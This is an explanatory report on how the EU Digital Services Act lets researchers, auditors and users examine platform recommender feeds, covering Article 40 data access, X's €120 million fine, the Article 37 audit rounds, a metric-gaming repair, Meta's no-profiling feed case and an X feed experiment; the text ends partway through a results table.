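Suppose a platform doubles the ranking weight on replies, and over the next month more of its users click on betting advertisements. The new weight might be responsible, because arguments keep people in the feed longer and the platform can show them more advertisements. But a football tournament might have started in the same month. An outsider with only public posts can't distinguish between these explanations, and may not know that the weight changed.

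A platform company can often measure the effect of a change to its feed, because it constantly runs A/B tests, in which software randomly gives some users a new version and leaves others with the old one. In an invented example, 100,000 users have each version for a month, and 2,000 people with the old version click on a betting advertisement, compared with 2,300 with the new one. A sports tournament that month would affect both groups alike, so it could not explain the difference of 0.3 percentage points, and chance is an unlikely explanation too (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.43). The company's exposure logs, which record what each user saw and when, help to explain the result. If people with the new version saw 15% more betting advertisements, that alone could account for the extra clicks. If they saw no more than the others, something about the new version probably made them more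 likely to click.

Outside researchers can run some experiments without a platform's help. X offers both an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could assign nearly 5,000 users to one or the other. But they could not have changed how much weight X's system gave to replies for those users, or found out what an earlier change in that weight had done. Even with internal logs, which record clicks and viewing time, researchers would need a survey to learn whether people's opinions changed.

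### Two routes under Article 40

Researchers long depended on companies' goodwill for data, and companies have become less willing to share it. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that in 2023 Twitter withdrew its free research API, an interface through which software can request data in bulk. Meta closed CrowdTangle, another widely used research tool, a year later.

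Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal claim to data from very large platforms. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), an official guide for applicants, describes two routes.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can request | Anything publicly accessible on the platform, such as posts | Data the public cannot see |
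| Who decides | The platform | The national authority where the platform has its EU base |
| Must applicants belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| Must they commit to publishing their results free of charge? | No | Yes |
| In effect since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask for no more than they need. Their work must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, but the researchers themselves can live elsewhere.

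### From application to delivery

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants the results of the reply-weight test from a platform based in Ireland. The team would first look at the platform's data catalogue, a published list of data that researchers can request. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that catalogues need not be complete and that researchers can ask for data they omit. The team may have to do so, since the catalogues are still superficial, according to the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

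The team then applies through an online portal, either to the Dutch authority or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán. If the team chooses the Dutch authority, that body makes an initial assessment and forwards the application, but the Irish authority decides. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough. It lists seven things they must then demonstrate:

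1. affiliation with a research organisation
2. independence from commercial interests
3. disclosure of the project's funding
4. the ability to keep the data secure and confidential
5. a need for the requested data and time frames, in proportion to the purpose
6. a purpose connected with systemic risks or measures against them
7. a commitment to publish the results free of charge

Within 80 working days, the authority must either send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or explain to the researchers why it will not. The authority can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date. The request specifies the data and how the researchers will access them.

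The platform can ask the authority to amend the request, for example because the data do not exist or because encryption prevents the company from reading them. Commercial sensitivity does not automatically justify refusal, but the authority may impose stricter security to protect trade secrets, much as inspectors can be shown ranking code in confidence. The platform can also propose mediation, but the authority does not have to take part and keeps the final decision.

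The platform can deliver the data by sending them to the team or by letting the team analyse them in a secure computing environment. It should also provide documentation, including changelogs (records of what changed and when). The law firm Matheson (2026) notes that monitoring continues after delivery and that the researchers can lose access at any time.

### The first applications

National authorities had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access, though a Commission official said that regulators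 were getting closer after a difficult start. On 16 September, more than ten months after the route opened, Bruns wrote that the authorities had still not approved any applications.

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their team's refused request for TikTok data. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study whether hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably provide, and for internal data, including reports of objectionable content, records of sharing outside TikTok, and the guidelines its staff used to enforce its rules.

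The team applied to the Dutch authority on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish authority, Coimisiún na Meán, notified them that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved their affiliation, because their documents were not in a language it accepts. They had also said too little about their commercial independence, their security measures, why they needed the data and time frames they had requested, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data. They therefore met the other two criteria, on funding and systemic risk, so the authority apparently accepted that the subject was suitable.

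Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the request like a research grant application, but Article 40 is a legal procedure, and a company can challenge its outcome in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection officer from the start. They also defend the strict standard because the data could expose some of Europe's most serious vulnerabilities.

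The refusal is still a worrying sign for smaller universities. Two of the team's three members had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure, and all three worked in a country with its own authority to advise them. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a commentary by researchers involved in EU policy, describes a further difficulty. Funders want to see that a project has data before they pay for it, but researchers need money to try to get the data.

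The lack of approvals does not mean that the authorities refused every applicant. They ask applicants several rounds of questions, and the Irish authority handles most of the platforms. But as of mid-September, no researcher had been able to use this route to study how a ranking change affected people.

### The fine on X

The European Commission has enforced researchers' access to public data more vigorously. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three grounds for the fine: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams, its advertising archive was unreliable and not transparent enough, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

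The details became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted copy of the decision, presenting it as evidence of censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the findings on researchers' access, which accounted for €40 million of the fine. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled applications part-time, and X sometimes kept applicants waiting more than a month but demanded their replies within two weeks. X also steered rejected researchers towards paid access, although it offered the same data under the DSA that it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month.

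X had rejected some applicants because they lived outside the EU. It also argued that research had to concern X's own systems and be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the Union. This reading would exclude a study of how foreign governments use posts to influence elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. The Commission rejected this interpretation. It also said that X could not charge for access, require applicants to belong to an institution, or forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data.

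The ruling on scraping gives some support to Solarova and colleagues' argument that Article 40(12) overrides platforms' terms of service. Researchers who meet the conditions do not need to ask permission first, though X may block them until they show that they qualify. The ruling does not settle whether sock-puppet tests have the same protection.

#### The compliance plan and the appeals

X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 to present a plan for its advertising archive and researchers' access. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 16 July 2026 that the Commission had approved that plan. X promised eligible researchers free access to public data, faster screening of their applications and new terms that allow them to scrape. It also promised more information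 and better search in the archive.

X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national authorities, had judged the audit arrangements too weak and the plan as a whole insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

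X is trying to have the decision annulled. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases filed on 16 February 2026, one by two X companies, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Elon Musk himself. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises X.AI Holdings' eight arguments. Several concern procedure or which companies can be held liable, but one is that the Commission's reading of Article 40(12) is unlawfully broad. If the court accepted that argument, its ruling would threaten the rules on cost and scraping for researchers on every very large platform. In September the US Justice Department asked to join the case on X's side, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

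Platforms differ in how they handle requests for public data. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Even approved researchers may not get useful data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research API incomplete and full of bugs. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access.

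If X carries out its whole plan, researchers will be able to measure how widely users shared a false claim, but they still won't know which users saw it or what those users did next.

### Research on the company's terms

Companies have sometimes voluntarily let academics work with internal data. The best-known example is Meta's collaboration with outside researchers on the 2020 US election. According to *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the collaboration illustrates how a company's undisclosed ranking changes can bias the results of such research.

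Suppose that 12 of every 100 posts in a platform's ranked feed are normally misleading, compared with 8 in a chronological feed. Researchers randomly assign users to the two feeds during an election. Without telling the researchers, the company temporarily adjusts its ranking to push misleading posts down, reducing the number in the ranked feed to 7. The researchers find fewer misleading posts in the ranked feed and conclude that ranking protects users from them, when it normally shows users more.

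Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because everyone with the ranked feed gets the altered version. The comparison is correct for the weeks of the experiment, but it is a mistake to apply it to the feed that people use the rest of the time. A company could cause this problem without meaning to mislead anybody, since it may have good reasons to suppress false claims before an election.

The commentary calls such arrangements "independence by permission". The company chooses its partners and controls what they learn about its systems, even if it never interferes with their analysis. Under Article 40(4), an authority chooses the researchers, and changelogs could alert them to a temporary adjustment. The company still extracts the data, though, so the researchers need a way to notice omissions, such as comparing its logs with records donated by users or collected from test accounts.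 Mosnar and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that most of their accounts' likes were missing from the records TikTok gave them.

### Privacy and secure data rooms

Privacy is a serious objection to opening these records. An exposure log can reveal that someone watched videos about depression every night or lingered over posts from an extremist party. Removing names may not protect that person. If they publicly replied to three posts and only one row of the log contains all three replies, anyone with the log can identify that row as theirs and see what else they looked at.

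While the access rules were being drafted, platforms argued that researchers would be careless with internal data. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data through an academic's app, lends some support to that argument. But Bruns points out that platforms regularly sell data, so they do not treat sharing it as unacceptable in itself.

The main safeguard is the secure data room, which the EU rules call a secure processing environment. Researchers work on the data inside a protected computer system run by the platform or a third party, and the data never leave it. For the reply-weight test, they could count how many people in each group clicked and take out only the totals. This greatly reduces the risk of a leak, though someone has to check that the results do not identify individuals. If a third party runs the room, the platform also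 has less opportunity to watch what the researchers are investigating.

Data rooms make it harder for other scientists to check the work. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing the data with anyone outside the team, including the reviewers who assess a paper before publication. They suggest that academics may need new forms of review for very sensitive data. One possibility would be to let reviewers into the data room to rerun the analysis.

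### What counts as data

Even with a sound security plan, researchers must persuade the authority and the platform that what they are requesting counts as "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, found that neither the DSA nor the detailed rules adopted in 2025 define the word. An explanatory passage in those rules gives examples, including users' engagement histories, A/B test results, records of changes to content moderation and internal documents. The list is open-ended, which supports a broad reading.

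Several companies want a narrower definition of data. In comments on the draft rules, Amazon and Booking.com argued that it should cover only raw numerical datasets, which would exclude internal documents. X objected to giving out raw data. Meta said companies should not have to create data they do not already have, for example by building new logging software.

Meta's position is partly reasonable, since Article 40 gives researchers a right to data, not to commission engineering work. It also means that researchers probably cannot make a platform run a new experiment. They can ask only for the results of tests the company chose to run, which may not have measured what they want to know. A strict version of the rule would reward platforms for not recording harmful effects. The authority can at least examine whether the data do not exist, and whether the gap is permanent or temporary.

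Companies interpret the duty differently in their data catalogues. Meta and Google mostly refer researchers to existing datasets and APIs, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu list mainly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando has the broadest catalogue, which includes A/B tests and documents on moderation. This makes it harder for larger platforms to argue that listing their experiments is impractical.

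## Independent audits paid for by the platform

Researchers are still waiting for internal data, but Article 37 of the DSA already requires very large platforms to give the firms that audit them each year access to all relevant data, including data about their algorithms. An auditor could check things that outsiders cannot, such as whether a feed setting kept working all year. The audits published so far have rarely checked in that much depth.

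### From the contract to the platform's reply

The platform chooses, contracts and pays the audit firm. The firm checks the platform's compliance with each Digital Services Act (DSA) duty that applies to it, from complaint forms to recommender systems and systemic risks, and with any DSA codes of conduct the platform has signed. *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit by the accounting firm BDO, lists the three possible opinions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, and negative. Auditors who cannot reach an opinion must explain why. Holznagel explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that auditors must recommend ways to comply if an opinion is not positive.

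The platform then has a month to answer in an audit implementation report, where it can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), for example, answers an audit that FTI Consulting (2024) completed on 27 August that year.

A negative opinion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 60 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would avoid a negative overall opinion only about 2% of the time. Most platforms can therefore expect a negative overall opinion, so the opinions on individual duties are more informative.

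### Three rounds of results

Platforms published the first audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The second round followed a year later, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds.

| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
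|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative opinions on recommender duties | 13% to 25%, depending on the duty | 0% |
| Negative opinions on manipulative interface design | about 26% | 5% |

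These figures make the platforms look somewhat better than they should. The shares of the three kinds of opinion on individual duties add up to 100% in both years, so KPMG apparently left out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion, including some of the most important. In 2025, 17% of services received no opinion on whether they had taken adequate measures against systemic risks, and only 30% received a fully positive one. KPMG also audits some of the platforms, including TikTok, so it has an interest in showing that audits work.

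Although auditors issued no negative opinions on recommender systems, KPMG found that many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight the factors that shape their feeds. In the earlier example, those weights alone decided whether the election post or the garden photograph came first.

Auditors also seem to apply different standards to manipulative design. The only negative opinion in 2025 concerned one platform's endless scrolling and time-limited offers. Many other services have endless scrolling, and their auditors either accepted it or gave no opinion.

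Platforms had not yet published all the documents for the third round by 1 December 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. In one available document, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected the company's reasons for refusing to check every user's age. Future rounds will cover more services, because the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

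### How auditors tested the feeds

Albert read all 19 first-round audit reports and found that, on systemic risk, auditors mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Such an audit could confirm that a platform had listed betting advertisements as a risk and named a countermeasure, without showing whether people with a gambling problem saw fewer of those advertisements.

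Auditors tried to test some of the more specific duties. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, in which auditors had to establish whether users could select and change how each platform ranked their feeds.

At YouTube, EY changed the options and compared the recommendations before and after. At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed only that the options were available and easy to reach, which does not show that they worked. At TikTok, KPMG tried to determine whether changing a setting had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period. It said it could not tell, because it had too little evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during that time.

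Platforms constantly update their software, so a longer test is more likely to catch a fault. Suppose a switch that turns off personalisation works on 250 days of the year, and a faulty update disables it on the other 115. An auditor who tries it on one random day has a 68% chance of finding nothing wrong. Testing on ten random days cuts that chance to about 2%.

The frankness of KPMG, TikTok's auditor, probably made TikTok look worse than its rivals. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative opinions where KPMG admitted the limits of its tests, while YouTube received positive ones on claims that EY did not support with figures. A reader who compared the opinions might conclude that TikTok's settings were less effective, but the opinions differed because the auditors had tried to establish different things. The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports,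 and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

Some auditors openly limited what they would assess. Holznagel quotes EY's statement in its YouTube audit that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. Yet EY also inspected YouTube's code and model documentation, and reported that they matched the company's public description of its main ranking parameters. Checks like this, which outsiders cannot make, justify giving auditors privileged access.

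#### Whose definition of compliance?

Many terms in the DSA, such as "timely" and "without undue delay", have to be defined before an audit can begin. Auditors have largely left this to the platforms. EY's contract for the Facebook audit ruled out legal interpretation, so EY used the text of the law and, where available, Meta's own definitions as its criteria. Facebook took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. BDO's report likewise makes X responsible for interpreting its own duties and developing benchmarks.

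In this kind of audit, the auditor can confirm that a platform meets its own target without asking whether the target is good enough. Holznagel gives the example of the feed without profiling that Facebook and Instagram must offer. Campaigners had complained that users' choice of this feed did not last, but EY did not mention this as a problem and had never spelled out that the law might require the choice to last.

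Solarova and colleagues found the same difficulty with the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. The ban applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. In its audits of Meta, EY interpreted this as referring to users' stated age, so it did not have to examine whether Meta could recognise children who lied about their age.

### Withheld opinions and X's new auditor

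In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had handled systemic risks, because the European Commission was already investigating those services. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry association whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

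The auditors' concern is reasonable, because a positive opinion could mislead readers if investigators had already found evidence of a breach. But every auditor works with incomplete evidence, and could give an opinion on what it has seen while mentioning the investigation. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to decline to judge a duty because it is under investigation. The platforms had not obstructed the auditors either. EY reported that Facebook cooperated fully, but gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties.

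FTI Consulting's first-round audit of X showed that an auditor could proceed during an investigation. FTI concluded that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on these duties. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. X had counted this only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could also create risks.

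X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It said that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which was still investigating, might reach a different conclusion. For the second round it hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and withheld its opinion on ten provisions, including the rules on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access to public data. The Commission fined X under all three of these sets of rules in December 2025, soon after the audit appeared.

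BDO counted 75 provisions in its audit and left ten of them unjudged. For another 14, X reported no relevant events during the year, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. BDO could test X's conduct on the remaining 51, and its opinions on all of them were positive or positive with comments. It called its overall opinion negative because of the ten provisions it had not judged. But the rules quoted in its report require at least one negative opinion on a duty for the overall opinion to be negative, and BDO had given none.

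X may have had other reasons for changing firms. Some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically because a long relationship can weaken an auditor's independence. But Albert notes that X and AliExpress were the only two of the original 19 services to switch, and X could expect BDO to withhold opinions where FTI had criticised it. Article 37 doesn't prevent a platform from dropping a critical auditor, though Pornhub's experience shows that platforms don't always do so.

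### Better scores without less harm

Auditors can measure a platform's results rather than check its paperwork, for instance by estimating how much harmful material its feed recommends to teenagers. But a platform that knows how the auditor calculates this estimate can improve its score without making the feed safer. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses one way a platform could do this, by changing how it presents harmful material.

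A platform can show a video promoting dangerous dieting with the caption "How I stopped eating" or "My wellness journey". Burnat and Davidson call each version a variant and group variants with the same meaning into a semantic class. All the variants in a class are equally harmful, but the software that scores them for the auditor may detect the harm only in the version with the blunter caption.

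The audit score is an average, weighted by how often the platform recommends each variant:

M = x₁m₁ + x₂m₂ + … + xₙmₙ

Here x is a variant's share of all recommendations and m is its harm score, from 0 to 1. The actual harm, H, is the share of recommendations that are harmful. Burnat and Davidson want an audit score to have two properties:

- **Manipulation invariance:** the score stays the same if the platform swaps one variant for another in the same class.
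- **Certification:** the score guarantees a limit on actual harm, of the form H ≤ γM + β, whatever the platform chooses to recommend. The auditor sets the numbers γ and β in advance.

#### A worked example

Suppose a harmful video scores 0.9 with the blunt caption and 0.1 with the gentle one, and a harmless video scores 0.1. The platform passes the audit if its recommendations have an average score of 0.2 or less. With the blunt caption, at most 125 of every 1,000 recommendations can be harmful, because 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2.

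If the platform changes only the caption, its harm score falls to 0.1 and the company can announce that it has halved the score, even though teenagers still see the dieting video just as often. The platform could even recommend only that video and still pass.

Burnat and Davidson's fix, the semantic envelope, gives every variant the highest score in its class, so the gentle caption also scores 0.9.

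| What the platform recommends | Harmful recommendations per 1,000 | Original score | Score with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some dieting videos, blunt caption | 125 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The same videos, gentle caption | 125 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Only dieting videos, gentle caption | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The repaired score also limits the share of recommendations that can be harmful. Every harmful recommendation adds at least 0.9 to the total before averaging, so a platform that scores 0.2 can have at most 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, harmful recommendations. With the original scores, the same calculation gives 0.2/0.1, or 200%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

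Averaging the scores within each class would also stop the platform from gaining by switching captions. But both captions would then score 0.5, and the platform could pass with 25% of its recommendations harmful, instead of 12.5%. Burnat and Davidson prove that the envelope gives the lowest possible scores if all variants in a class must score the same and none may score less than it did originally.

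They also simulated 500 invented catalogues, with a platform that tried to maximise its own benefit while passing the audit. With the original scores, the platform recommended only harmful material in every simulation. With the envelope, the harmful share averaged 11.6%, and the platform's benefit fell from 0.887 to 0.684 on their scale. That loss is a reason to expect platforms to resist the change. The simulations do not show how often real platforms game audits, since the researchers invented the scores and designed the catalogues to contain low-scoring versions of harmful items.

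#### What the repair requires

The auditor has to decide which variants mean the same thing and publish the rule for grouping them. High average accuracy is not enough, because if even one harmful video is put in a harmless group, the platform can concentrate its recommendations on that video. Burnat and Davidson add an allowance for such errors to the limit, but the auditor can justify the allowance only by checking every variant or by measuring how likely each one is to be misgrouped.

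The repair closes one loophole in a kind of measurement that most DSA auditors have not yet tried. It still fails if the software misses every version of a harmful message. For example, if the highest score in one harmful class were 0.05, an audit score of 0.2 would give a limit of 400%. The repair also doesn't stop a platform from inventing a new kind of caption after the auditor has fixed the list, or from lobbying for an easier test.

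### The case for keeping the audits

Even weak audits have produced information that platforms had not published, such as Facebook's 72-hour limit and its threshold for suspending people who repeatedly post illegal material. Facebook blocked them for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. Holznagel considers that surprisingly lenient, and could say so only because the audit disclosed it.

The reports also create a public record. It includes FTI's criticisms of X, X's refusal to act on them and BDO's silence a year later, so regulators and courts can compare what X knew with what it did. Scott and Jahangir describe a searchable library of the reports that their publication, Tech Policy Press, has built for AI assistants, which makes such comparisons much easier across hundreds of pages. Albert is severe about the first two rounds but accepts that audits give basic visibility into how platforms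 comply.

There is also some evidence of improvement. Negative opinions on individual duties nearly halved between the first two rounds, and KPMG reports progress on several specific problems, including missing advertising archive data. In the second round, auditors of recommender systems did at least some direct testing at every service, because no platform's internal controls were good enough to rely on alone. Platforms probably fixed some of the faults auditors pointed out. But the set of services changed, X's auditor changed, and companies learned what auditors wanted to see, so the fall in negative opinions makes improvement for users look better established than it is.

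The totals are a poor guide to manipulation, as Wikipedia's results illustrate. Wikipedia, which carries no advertising, had no negative opinions in 2024 but a higher share than any other service in 2025. This was partly because its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article.

### Choosing auditors and setting standards

Solarova and colleagues mention two alternatives to letting platforms choose their own auditors: compulsory rotation of audit firms and publicly funded audit bodies. Rotation alone would not have prevented X's switch of auditors, and would have given X a respectable reason for it. A public body that did the audits itself, or assigned a firm to each platform, would remove auditors' incentive to be lenient. Platforms could still pay through a common fund. But the public body would need to attract people who understand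 recommender systems, and it would face political pressure.

Holznagel's proposals mostly concern audit standards. Under them, auditors would interpret the law themselves, judge whether risk measures work, invite evidence from outsiders and stop leaving out duties that are under investigation. The Commission could encourage this by supporting voluntary audit standards or revising its detailed rules on audits. It could also treat a poor audit as a breach by the platform, or question whether the audit firm was qualified. Platforms and auditors currently have no reason to fear a weak audit, and these last two measures would give them one.

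Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with automated accounts, like those outside researchers already run. In their example, an auditor runs a 20-day version of the German TikTok test with accounts posing as minors and adults, and compares how many advertisements match the accounts' interests. Auditors could repeat the test throughout the year, which would address the problem KPMG had at TikTok.

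Solarova and colleagues would conclude that a platform profiles minors if minors do not see significantly fewer matching advertisements than adults. But with too few accounts, as in the diet-video example, a real difference may not be statistically significant, and the auditor could wrongly accuse a platform of profiling minors. The auditor should instead decide beforehand how much matching would count as evidence of profiling, and use enough accounts to detect it.

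Using the same tests would make audits of different platforms comparable, but platforms would also know what to prepare for. A regulator could publish the measure and the pass mark while keeping the test accounts, dates and search terms secret until afterwards. That would make it harder for a platform to behave well only during the test.

The Commission could consider such changes in its current review of the DSA. According to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026), the Commission opened a six-week call for feedback on 4 December 2026 and must complete the review by November 2027. The review will consider how companies comply with the law and what part outside groups should play in enforcing it.

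## Letting users choose or replace the feed

Audits, archives and data access help outsiders find out how a feed works, but a user who dislikes her feed also needs a way to change it. She might turn profiling off, so that the platform stops using her past behaviour to pick posts. She might instead adjust the personalised feed with buttons or sliders, or have somebody other than the platform rank the posts she sees. EU law guarantees only the option of turning profiling off, and only on very large platforms.

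### A feed without profiling

That option comes from Article 38 of the DSA. If a platform offers several versions of its feed, Article 27 requires it to let users choose between them directly and easily.

A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological, because Article 38 doesn't specify how the platform should order posts. The platform could rank them by their popularity with all users. Suppose a keen gardener never argues online. Her personalised feed gives the garden photograph from the earlier example a 40% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and gives the election post 2% and 0.1%. If a reply counts as much as 27 likes, the photograph scores 0.535 and the election post 0.047. She then turns profiling off, and the platform uses the average user's chances from the original example. The election post now scores 0.37 and the photograph 0.254, so the provocative post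 moves to the top. Turning profiling off stops the platform from using her weaknesses, but it also stops it from using her tastes, and it doesn't change the weight on replies.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. In them, the Board says that platforms should present the feed options equally, should not nudge users towards profiling and should honour what they choose. While a user has the option without profiling on, the platform should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile them. Otherwise it could keep building the profile and use it if the user switches back.

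The EDPB adds that showing someone particular content may sometimes count as an automated "decision" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, notably if the consequences are serious. The GDPR restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. If a feed kept steering a gambling addict towards betting videos, for example, the platform might need that person's explicit consent. This interpretation is still untested, and the EDPB's guidelines do not bind courts.

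### Meta's settings in court

Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but Bits of Freedom argued in its lawsuit that Meta made them hard to find and did not let users keep them. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), the option was hidden behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to functions such as private messages. The group said Meta had an interest in steering users to the profiled feed, where it could show more advertisements based on their interests and behaviour.

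On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases. According to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), the court ordered Meta to make a feed without profiling easy to choose for each type of content, including the homepage, short videos and comments. Meta also had to keep a user's choice in place when they moved around the app or reopened it. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains that the court treated the automatic return to a profiled feed as a prohibited dark pattern, a design that manipulates users' choices. Golunova's *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (2025) notes that the orders covered only Dutch users.

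Even a determined user may give up on a setting that keeps resetting itself. Someone who opens Instagram eight times a day and needs three taps each time to restore her chosen feed would make nearly 9,000 taps a year, while someone who prefers the profiled feed would make none. EY had not mentioned this problem when it audited Facebook and Instagram, so it took a lawsuit to establish that the law requires platforms to keep the user's choice.

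Getting Meta to comply took longer. The court gave the company two weeks, which would have put the changes in place before the Dutch elections at the end of October. Bits of Freedom reported on 28 October 2025 that Meta had said this was impossible and that the appeal court had granted it a limited postponement. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026), Bits of Freedom said that it had won twice and had spent months using Meta's apps more than ever before to check whether the company was obeying the court.

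In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri (2026) regards the case as an important early example of private parties enforcing the DSA, and expects it may influence how the rest of the EU interprets users' control over recommender systems. The case also shows that a nominal right to choose can take a lot of work to enforce.

### How many people switch

One of the few public figures on how many people leave an algorithmic feed comes from X. In 2023 X had a default algorithmic tab, "For you", and a chronological tab, "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 24% of the American users surveyed said they were using the chronological feed.

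These people used X at least several times a month and belonged to a survey panel, so they may have known more about X's settings than most users. Those on the chronological feed were also more likely than those on the algorithmic feed to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). The share of users on a chronological feed could easily be lower on a platform that hides the option or keeps resetting it.

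Some of the other 76% surely preferred the algorithm, while others had never thought about it. The nudge experiments suggest that many people keep a default even after being told about it, so the number who leave a default feed is a poor measure of how many would have chosen that feed.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues then tested how the choice of feed affects people's opinions. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov in July 2023, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, regardless of which one they had been using, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed both the opening and closing surveys. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

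This design amounts to two experiments. The first compares participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with those who stayed on the chronological feed (1,206 people in total). The second compares participants who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed with those who kept the algorithm on (3,759 in total).

| Answer or behaviour at the end | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Turned algorithm off |
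|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
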